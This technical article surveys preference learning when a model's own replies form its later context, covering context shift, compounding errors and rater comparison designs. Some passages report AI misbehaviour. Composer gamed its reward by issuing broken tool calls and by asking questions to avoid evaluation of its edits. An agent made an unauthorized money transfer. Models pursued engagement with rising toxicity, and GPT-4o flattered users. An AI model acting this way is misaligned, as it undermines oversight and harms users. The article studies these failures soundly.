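# Preference learning when the learner generates its own context

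## The fixed-prompt assumption and the ways a learner breaks it

Preference learning trains a model from comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answers people pick. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

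The standard theory assumes that prompts come from a source outside the model, in proportions that don't depend on the model's replies. This describes a single question and answer fairly well. It fits poorly when a chatbot is ten turns into a conversation and has written half of the text it is responding to, when a coding agent reads the output of commands it ran earlier, or when a company trains its next model on chats with the current one.

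### How a model learns from comparisons

The process starts with a prompt $x$, such as a customer's question. The model produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a rater marks the better one. Researchers treat the model as a *policy*, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives every input a probability distribution over responses. They also suppose that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, which raters perceive with some noise. The usual way to write this down is the Bradley–Terry model:

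$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of one unit gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of two units gives it 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for these probabilities from an older theory of discrete choice, in which a person adds a random error to each option's value and picks the option with the highest total.

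The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards for the same prompt, so adding some amount $f(x)$ to every reward for a given prompt $x$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. A learner can therefore tell from comparisons which response suits a prompt better, but not whether one prompt is a better situation to be in than another.

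A separate network, the *reward model* $r_\phi$, learns to reproduce the raters' choices. Writing $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\ (y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, learned from about 33,000 prompts of this kind. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each, and two raters agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so the noise in the formula has plenty to account for.

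The policy then trains against the reward model, under a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to unusual responses that the reward model was not trained on and may score wrongly.

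Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution of the problem above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

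The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

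Minimising the preference loss raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. The loss's normalising term cancels only when both responses share a prompt, so the loss has to change for conversations that diverge over several turns.

### Where the fixed prompts enter

Every average in these formulas starts by drawing a prompt $x$ from $\rho$. In the reward model's loss, $\rho$ determines which prompts the model learns to score accurately. In the policy's objective, it determines which prompts' rewards count and where the penalty keeps the policy close to its reference. DPO inherits $\rho$ implicitly from the prompts in its dataset. Changing $\pi$ does not change $\rho$ in any of these formulas.

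For single replies, the exact choice of $\rho$ would not matter if the policy had unlimited data and capacity. The solution $\pi^*$ is determined separately for each prompt, so training would produce the same policy under any distribution that includes every prompt. In practice data and capacity are limited, so a model becomes good mainly at the kinds of prompts it is trained on.

InstructGPT's training environment builds in the fixed-prompt assumption. It presents a random customer prompt, scores one response and ends the episode. Decision theorists call a one-shot problem like this a contextual bandit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this setup is appealing partly because the learner doesn't need to explore how its surroundings react. The assumption remains standard. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026)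 begins its analysis by drawing contexts from a fixed distribution $\rho$, although its subject is how training exploits a preference model's errors.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of an agent playing video games or controlling a simulated robot, and they kept comparing clips as the agent trained. When the researchers fitted the reward offline instead, results were poor, because the mix of situations an agent visits changes as it learns. In the table-tennis game Pong, offline fitting sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long volleys. The one-reply setting later used for language models removed this difficulty by leaving out the situations that come after the reply.

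### A conversation as a sequential decision problem

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) treats a conversation as a series of decisions. A user opens with $x_1 \sim \rho$, and the policy replies with $y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)$. The user then responds with $x_2 \sim T(\cdot \mid x_1, y_1)$, where $T$ describes how users respond. $T$ is random because two people may respond differently to the same answer. After $H$ turns, the complete conversation, or *trajectory*, receives a single reward.

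The *context*, or history, at turn $h$ is everything the model conditions on, its own earlier replies included:

$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, y_{h-1}, x_h).$$

In sequential decision theory, the context is the state, the response is the action, and the user's reply is a random transition to the next state. Agents that use tools fit the same scheme. *State-OPD* (2026) represents an agent's history as a task instruction followed by alternating observations and responses. The environment executes the action in each response, and the result, such as an error message or a web page, becomes the next observation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats a call to an external program as an action and its result as part of the next state.

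A single reply is also a sequence, since the model writes it one token at a time, and the same notation covers it. But within a reply, each step only appends what the model has just written, while between replies someone else adds text that the model cannot determine.

The *context distribution* $d_h^\pi$ records how often each context occurs at turn $h$ when policy $\pi$ is running. Because a context contains its entire past, its probability is a plain product:

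$$d_1^\pi(s_1) = \rho(x_1), \qquad d_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1}) = d_h^\pi(s_h)\;\pi(y_h \mid s_h)\;T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h).$$

The opening message is the only input whose frequency does not depend on the policy $\pi$. By the fifth turn, the probability of the context is a product that includes four factors of $\pi$, one for each earlier reply.

Many training pipelines cut a stored conversation just before its last reply and treat everything up to the cut as one long prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that Rafailov's group handled a multi-turn dialogue dataset this way. The training contexts then follow the distribution of the *logging policy*, the model that produced the stored conversations, but in use the new policy meets contexts it generated itself. The gap between the two distributions is *context shift*. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction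 in evaluation. A static test, which can contain many turns, supplies fixed histories and judges the next reply, whereas in an interactive task the reply affects what the model sees next.

Three further terms describe how researchers generate and judge parts of a conversation. *Roll-in* is the process that produces the history up to a turn, and *rollout* is the process that continues from there to the end. The two need not use the same policy. The *Q-value* is the expected final result of giving a certain response in a certain context and then following a stated policy to the end:

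$$Q_h^\pi(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\text{complete conversation}) \mid s_h,\ y_h,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\big].$$

Such quantities are unusually easy to sample with language models, because an experimenter can return to any stored context by feeding the text back in and sampling a new continuation. Reinforcement learning in other settings often does not allow this.

The single-reply picture has now failed in two separate ways. The training data may contain the wrong contexts, which concerns $d_h^\pi$, and a response's value may depend on what it leads to, which concerns $Q_h^\pi$. The unknown offset $f(x)$ also matters here. It is harmless when a policy cannot choose its prompts, but a policy that steers a conversation partly chooses its contexts, and comparisons made separately within each context cannot rank those contexts.

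### Three routes of influence

**Later turns of the same conversation.** A model's earlier replies become part of the context for its later ones, without any retraining and from the first time anyone uses it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor trained on records of expert teaching. The tutor makes a small mistake in its first explanation, and the student objects or is confused. The expert records contain no history of this kind, so the tutor is more likely to make further mistakes, and errors can compound. Computer-use agents have the same problem. *UI-Copilot* (2026) contrasts training each step on stored action histories with running the agent on histories it generated itself, and argues for training on the self-generated histories.

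When a policy's interactions supply data for the next round of training, the policy changes $\rho$ itself and the set of comparisons that reach the developer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. At one time the pipeline discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool call. A broken call on a task the model was likely to fail therefore kept that failure out of the model's own training data, and training came to favour broken calls until the team counted them as negative examples.

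This loop also has older, slower versions. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT. For the first version, OpenAI had to ask its raters to write instructions, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom sent any. People had learned what each model was good for and wrote their prompts to match. The theory for this effect comes from *performative prediction*, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later learn from.

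User feedback can also enter training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI judged that they had probably amplified the flattery that led it to withdraw the update. The update also made several other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

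The third route changes the preferences of the people who give the feedback, whereas the first two would exist even if those preferences stayed fixed. After a month with the system, a person may label the same pair of responses differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an everyday example, in which participants talked with an AI daily for four weeks. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. With non-personal topics, preference for the AI hardly changed (20.2% to 19.0%).

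The effect may not require a system that adapts to its user. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 992 participants over five days, found that several changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure and less from personalisation. Both studies support the claim that the system changes people's attitudes, but neither measured how much those changes alter the labels used to train the model.

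Formally, a single reward function $r$ no longer describes the rater. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with a family $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can affect. The same event may then be good by the preferences a person held before it and bad by those they hold after it, or the reverse.

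### A two-turn support conversation

Raters who see only an assistant's first reply can prefer the one less likely to solve the problem. In an invented example, a customer tells a support assistant, "I can't log in." The assistant can guess at the cause and recommend a password reset, or it can ask which error message appears. Raters who see only these first replies prefer the guess 70% of the time, because it looks complete while the question looks like a delay. The guess solves the problem with probability 0.5, while the question, followed by the customer's answer and a second reply, solves it with probability 0.8. If a solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, these probabilities are the Q-values of the two first replies.

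Now let raters compare whole conversations, one from each approach. They prefer the one that solved the problem and toss a coin when both did or neither did. If the two conversations succeed or fail independently, there are four cases:

| | Question leads to a solution (0.8) | Question fails (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess solves it (0.5)** | 0.40, tie | 0.10, guess preferred |
| **Guess fails (0.5)** | 0.40, question preferred | 0.10, tie |

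The questioning assistant wins outright in 0.40 of comparisons and takes half of the ties:

$$0.40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.65.$$

Under this rule, the winning probability is one half plus half the difference in Q-values, so here it is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.65$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choices of raters who judge first replies imply a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of the guess, while the choices of raters who judge whole conversations imply a gap of $\log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ in favour of the question.

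Suppose the reference policy guesses half the time, so that it solves 65% of problems, and set $\beta = 1$. The exact solution given earlier then reproduces the raters' split. After training on first replies, the assistant guesses 70% of the time and solves $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 59\%$ of problems, down from 65%. After training on whole conversations, it asks 65% of the time and solves $0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.65 \times 0.8 = 69.5\%$. A weaker penalty moves these solve rates further apart, towards 50% and 80%. Training also changes how many second-turn contexts contain a customer's answer to a question, from half under the reference policy to 30% after training on first replies or 65% after training on whole conversations.

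The advantage of asking depends on what the assistant does next. An assistant that used the customer's answer poorly, and solved only 40% of problems after asking, would win just 45% of the same comparisons. Lang and colleagues make the general point that a rater can hardly tell whether answering or asking was the better move without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response.

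Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) implemented this idea in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that raters of single replies favour complete but presumptuous answers, so they labelled replies by the outcome one exchange later. The questions were short and factual, and many had several possible readings. A simulated user with one reading in mind answered the model's clarifying question, and the label recorded whether the final answer fitted that reading. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. This tie rule would reverse the result above if it were applied to one pair of support conversations at a time, because the question wins outright in only 40% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues compare accuracy averaged over users, so 0.8 would beat 0.5 and the tie rule would not apply.

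One experiment took three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each already trained to ask clarifying questions, and used DPO to improve the questions. When the labels came from a reward model built on 3.8 million single-reply comparisons, the F1 score of the final answers (a 0–100 measure combining precision and recall) changed by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points. When the labels were based on outcomes one exchange later, it rose by 6.9, 5.0 and 5.1. This is good evidence that looking one exchange ahead improves the labels, at least where the answers are short and checkable. The outcome-based labels came from simulated users, so the experiment does not measure how often human raters prefer a guess to a clarifying question.

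A model can also learn to avoid evaluation by asking questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to a user's code, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. During training, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell until Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend and changed the reward.

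## Testing whether self-generated context is hurting a system

An assistant may do well on its first reply and badly on its eighth because of context shift, because later turns are harder, or because models often lose accuracy as their input grows, whoever wrote it. Training a model on its own conversations addresses context shift but may do little about length, so a developer should find out which problem the system has before changing the training.

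### Comparing a policy with itself

The test starts with stored conversations. Cut them just before turn $h$, let the current policy reply, and score the replies. Then start the same policy from the same opening messages, let it write its own side of the conversation up to turn $h$, and score its reply there. With $g(s,y)$ as the score of reply $y$ in context $s$, the gap at turn $h$ is

$$G_h = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\mathrm{log}},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[g(s,y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[g(s,y)\big],$$

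where $d_h^{\mathrm{log}}$ is the context distribution of the logging policy. The same policy writes the scored reply in both terms, so only the histories differ. The gap should be zero at the first turn, which makes a useful check on the set-up. If errors compound, a plot of $G_h$ against $h$ will climb.

A climbing gap still doesn't prove that errors are to blame. To find out, take the self-written histories, replace each mistake with correct text of about the same length, and score the policy once more. Here is an invented set of results:

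| History in front of the model | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Opening message only (turn 1) | 95% |
| Logged history (turn 8) | 90% |
| Self-written history (turn 8) | 75% |
| Self-written history with errors corrected (turn 8) | 88% |

The gap at turn 8 is 15 points. Correcting the errors recovers 13 of those points, so most of the harm comes from the model's own mistakes. The drop from 95% to 88% remains even when the history contains no errors, and it reflects both length and any extra difficulty of late turns.

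One mistake in a running calculation can make every later total wrong. A grader who checks totals will then count that mistake again at each turn, and the curve will fall. It is better to check whether each reply correctly updates the previous one, and to report the final outcome separately. Selection can also distort the comparison. When a logging policy solves the easy problems by turn 3, its turn-8 histories all come from hard ones. The comparison should therefore use the same problems on both sides and state how many conversations reached each turn.

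Correcting the assistant's errors in a real conversation is awkward because the user has reacted to them. If a mistake is gone but the user's complaint about it is still there, the history makes no sense, so a person or a simulated user has to rewrite the replies that follow.

The errors can also be hard to find. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that notes the opposite. Every flight it then suggests is wrong, but when the user turns one down, the refusal does not show which of the assistant's assumptions was at fault. Their method, Loci, works out which of the assistant's earlier interpretations would have ruled out each thing the user might have wanted. It weighs these possibilities by plausibility and gives every interpretation a probability of being wrong. In tests with planted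 errors, at the highest error rate, the interpretation Loci rated most likely to be wrong was a real error in 74.4% of failed conversations, against 62.8% for the best alternative method. A correction step that relies on such a method will leave some errors in place, so a test that uses it will understate the harm they do.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test on coding agents. They let a small student model work alone on 100 software tasks and measured how far its token probabilities diverged from those of its teacher, a larger model, in the contexts the student reached. When the student learned only from the teacher's own runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 later in training. It stayed near 0.10 when the training histories included some of the student's own turns. The late rise fits context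 shift, but without the same measurement on teacher-written histories, ordinary overfitting could also explain it.

### How fast the harm can grow

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on what context shift can cost. Their setting pays a reward at every turn, of size at most $R_{\max}$, where the previous section had a single reward at the end. Two distances enter the proof. The deviation $\varepsilon_h$ measures how differently the new policy and the logging policy reply at turn $h$, averaged over logged histories. The mismatch $\Delta_h$ measures how differently the two policies' histories are distributed at that turn:

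$$\varepsilon_h = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\mathrm{log}}}\big\|\pi(\cdot\mid s) - \pi_{\mathrm{log}}(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1, \qquad \Delta_h = \big\|d_h^{\pi} - d_h^{\mathrm{log}}\big\|_1.$$

Both measures sum absolute differences in probability, so they range from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. A deviation of 0.02 means the policies place 1% of their probability on different replies.

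The proof first looks at a history together with the reply to it. Two policies can differ on this pair because they reached different histories or because they reply differently to the same one, and the triangle inequality limits the total difference to $\Delta_h + \varepsilon_h$. The user then responds. Users follow the same rule $T$ whichever policy they are talking to, and passing two distributions through the same random step cannot move them further apart. The mismatch at the next turn therefore satisfies

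$$\Delta_{h+1} \le \Delta_h + \varepsilon_h, \qquad \Delta_1 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_h \le \sum_{i=1}^{h-1} \varepsilon_i.$$

The expected reward at turn $h$ can differ by at most $R_{\max}$ times the distance between the history–reply pairs. Summing over all $H$ turns gives

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{log}})| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (\Delta_h + \varepsilon_h) \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=1}^{H} (H - i + 1)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

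where $J$ is the expected total reward. A deviation at the first turn counts $H$ times because it can spoil every turn after it, while a deviation at the last turn counts once.

With ten turns and a deviation of 0.02 at each, the weights add up to $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$, and the limit is $55 \times 0.02 \times R_{\max} = 1.1R_{\max}$. If early deviations left later histories unchanged, every $\Delta_h$ would be zero and the limit would be $10 \times 0.02 \times R_{\max} = 0.2R_{\max}$. With twenty turns, these limits are $4.2R_{\max}$ and $0.4R_{\max}$.

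Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the quadratic growth in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. A year later, they and Geoffrey Gordon showed that DAgger, a method in which the expert labels situations the learner itself has reached, can make the growth linear.

### Why the limit is a worst case

The actual loss comes close to the limit only if mistakes are disastrous and permanent. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of turns, and each turn earns $+R_{\max}$ while the conversation is on track and $-R_{\max}$ once it goes off track. If the policy never recovers, its expected loss over ten turns is $1.07R_{\max}$, just under the limit. If it has an even chance of recovering at each later turn, the loss is $0.35R_{\max}$. Over twenty turns, the loss is $3.95R_{\max}$ without recovery and $0.75R_{\max}$ with it, so the loss grows roughly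 in proportion to the length of the conversation when the policy can recover.

For language models, the limit is also loose because any change of wording counts as a deviation. Two assistants that give the same advice in different words can have a distance close to 2, which makes the formula useless. Because the theorem concerns the absolute difference in reward, it applies equally to deviations that improve the policy.

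The limit grows quadratically largely because every turn is rewarded. If only the final result is rewarded, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, only the last turn's term remains in the proof, and the limit becomes $R_{\max}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$, or 0.2 in the ten-turn example. That 0.2 is out of a maximum total reward of 1, while the earlier limit of 1.1 is out of 10. As a share of the maximum total reward, the possible harm grows linearly with length in both cases.

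Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further and show that imitation error need not grow quadratically with $H$. They consider an expert who always gives the same reply in the same context, and a copy that departs from the expert at some point in a conversation with probability $\delta$. The copy loses reward only if it departs, so its expected loss is at most $\delta$ times the range of the total reward. The classical argument gives a quadratic bound because it limits $\delta$ to $H$ times the error per turn, and the total reward to $H$ times the maximum per turn.

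The total reward does not grow with $H$ when the whole conversation has a fixed range of rewards, as it does with one final score. Whether $\delta$ grows with $H$ depends on the training loss. Language models usually learn by maximising the log-probability of the expert's text, which for a whole conversation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its replies. Training therefore fits complete conversations, and more demonstrations reduce $\delta$ directly. If one set of parameters serves every turn, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy need not increase with $H$. When rewards accumulate turn by turn, the loss in reward still grows linearly with $H$.

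The guarantee requires that the model be able to represent the expert's policy, and it weakens when the expert's replies are random. It is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, who take the deviation per turn as given, while Foster and colleagues ask how small training can make it. The guarantee covers only part of preference learning, which aims to depart from the logged behaviour and so leads to contexts where no expert has demonstrated what to do. How much those contexts hurt depends largely on whether models recover from their mistakes, which has to be tested experimentally.

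### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested recovery on a task with easy steps. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The inputs don't depend on the model's answers, so the researchers could rewrite its past answers without changing anything else in the conversation.

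Nearly all the models tested, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. If accuracy stayed at 99% per step, half of all runs would still be free of errors after about 69 steps. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best performer, fell below half within 15 turns. Its per-turn accuracy, measured by whether it correctly updated its own previous total, also declined over those turns.

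To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues filled the history with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its history contains its own earlier ones. This is possibly because these models learned to continue text in the most plausible way, and the most plausible continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

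Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse as errors were added to the history, although they were close to perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Neither did asking it to check its previous total, which also used up the context window sooner.

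Gemma3 12B also kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. Limiting the window suits a task like keeping a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A support assistant with the same window would lose what the customer said at the start.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The researchers read annotated failures of other agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. Nobody reran these agents with corrected histories, so the repeated errors may have had another cause.

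*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up, examined what happens to a single error. Serval had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger one record at a time and number each record. Without intervention, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own past answers, about 100 steps in. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. When each new message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

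This failure differs from self-conditioning. After the tampering, the model still correctly added one at every step, so Sinha and colleagues' grading method would find no new errors. Measuring only per-turn accuracy would therefore miss the problem, while measuring only final totals could not distinguish one inherited error from twenty new ones.

Serval also found that placing irrelevant prose and codes before every message made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. In a shorter version, 15 of 20 runs failed with the irrelevant text alone, none failed when an exact reminder followed it, and 19 failed when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from an experimenter who knew the right answer,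 which a deployed system often doesn't. Still, the results suggest that an agent should get important values from a trusted record at every step and not from its own earlier messages.

### Wrong turns in conversation

Unlike a ledger, ordinary conversations have the added difficulty that users seldom say everything they want at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving word problems into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at the start. Giving all the pieces at once as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

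Most of the damage was to consistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in the good runs fell 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. When they set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 for full instructions. Small differences in early replies were evidently enough to send conversations in different directions.

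In the transcripts, models gave complete answers before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those early answers when the missing details arrived. This may explain the effect, which appeared in conversations with as few as two turns.

Giving an instruction in pieces over a conversation differs from giving it all at once in more than the model's own replies, but one extra condition comes close to isolating their effect. After the conversation, the user listed all the information again in a final message and the model tried again. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on this last attempt, compared with 90.9 when it saw the same list with no conversation before it. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 66.5 and 84.4. The model had all the information in one message both times, so the earlier conversation caused the drop of 14 to 18 points. The conversations were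 short, so their length probably didn't cause it.

Thinking did not help here. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. Thinking may keep a model from copying its own arithmetic errors but not from guessing what a user wants.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure applies to that generation. Later work has focused on causes and fixes. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone will not close it. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's vague messages as explicit instructions, using guidelines drawn from past successes and failures. Loci, a system from Morosini and colleagues, keeps the conversation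 but corrects the assistant's notes on it. After a failed suggestion, it deletes the interpretations it is confident are wrong and asks the user about those it doubts. In free-form conversations, this cut the average number of extra turns needed to reach the right answer by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative. Because removing a few misreadings helped so much, the result is good evidence that those misreadings, and not the conversation as a whole, were hurting the assistant's performance.

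### When the score improves and the harm grows

In the experiments so far, self-generated context made the model worse at its task, but it can also make the model better at the task in a harmful way. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied a model that saw its earlier Twitter posts and revised them over several rounds to increase engagement. Engagement and toxicity both rose without any retraining. They call this *in-context reward hacking*, where the model pursues a goal more effectively as feedback accumulates in its context, but also causes side effects.

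The same thing can happen through actions. In another of their examples, an agent trying to pay a bill gets an error because the account holds too little money, so it moves money from a different account without permission. A test that presents the task once and grades only the first response would record the failed payment but miss the unauthorized transfer.

Pan and colleagues therefore recommended running evaluations for more rounds of feedback and including unusual events such as error messages. The diagnostic should also plot side effects by turn alongside task scores. In the Twitter case, a plot of engagement alone would show the model doing better on its own histories and would leave out the side effects.

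## Choosing what raters compare and training a reward model on it

If a system does badly on histories it wrote itself, its developer needs feedback on those histories. Raters can compare two replies to the same history, two continuations of the same history, or two complete conversations. The choice affects what the labels mean, how much they cost, and which mistakes the trained model learns from them.

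### Replies, continuations and whole conversations

Comparing single replies takes the least work, because a rater reads one history and two possible next replies, and nobody has to write or read what follows. The label identifies the difference in reward between the two replies given that history. But when a reply's worth depends on what happens next, raters have to imagine the rest, and their labels reflect guesses about a Q-value under an unspecified policy. In the support example, those guesses favoured the reply that looked complete.

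A developer can have a stated policy continue the conversation to the end from each of two replies to the same history, so the rater compares actual results instead of guessing them. The label then records which reply works out better when that policy continues. Each label requires two rollouts, and a real customer would remember the first during the second, so a simulated user is usually needed. The labels also go out of date, because a reply that depends on skilful follow-up becomes more valuable as the policy improves.

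Raters can also compare two whole conversations that start from the same opening message. The policy in training can write every assistant turn, so the labels cover histories that the policy really produces. They can also show which of two later situations is better to be in. But raters have much more to read, and the learner has to work out which turn mattered. If two conversations differ at eight turns, one label doesn't show which of the eight decided the preference. The shared opening message is important because otherwise conversations that start with an easy question would tend to be rated above those that start with a hard one, whatever the assistant did.

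Lang and colleagues tried all three on small language models that played a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student, with a larger model supplying the preferences. For each, they trained a reward model and then a policy. The policy trained on whole conversations won 60% of comparisons against the one trained on single replies, and 59% against the one trained on continued branches. The continued-branch policy did no better than the single-reply policy, winning 48.5% of comparisons against it. Lang and colleagues suggest that labels based on one policy's continuations become biased once training changes the policy. The winning policy was also trained with a different objective, which covered the whole conversation rather than one reply at a time, so the labels may not account for all of its advantage.

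### Estimating a difference in Q-values

Continuations from a shared history have a useful mathematical property. Take a history $s$, two replies $y$ and $y'$, and a policy $\mu$ that will write the assistant's side from then on. Let $R$ and $R'$ be the final rewards of the two continuations. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - R' \mid s, y, y'\big] = Q^{\mu}(s,y) - Q^{\mu}(s,y').$$

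One pair of continuations therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. A single estimate can be far off, but the average of many approaches the true difference. The learner doesn't need an estimate of how good the history $s$ was, because any amount that $s$ adds to both results cancels. REFUEL, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, uses this difference as its training target.

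The identity holds only if both branches restart from the same state, including any files or databases the agent has changed, and the same policy continues both. The developer must also keep every pair, because discarding pairs based on how they turned out would change the average.

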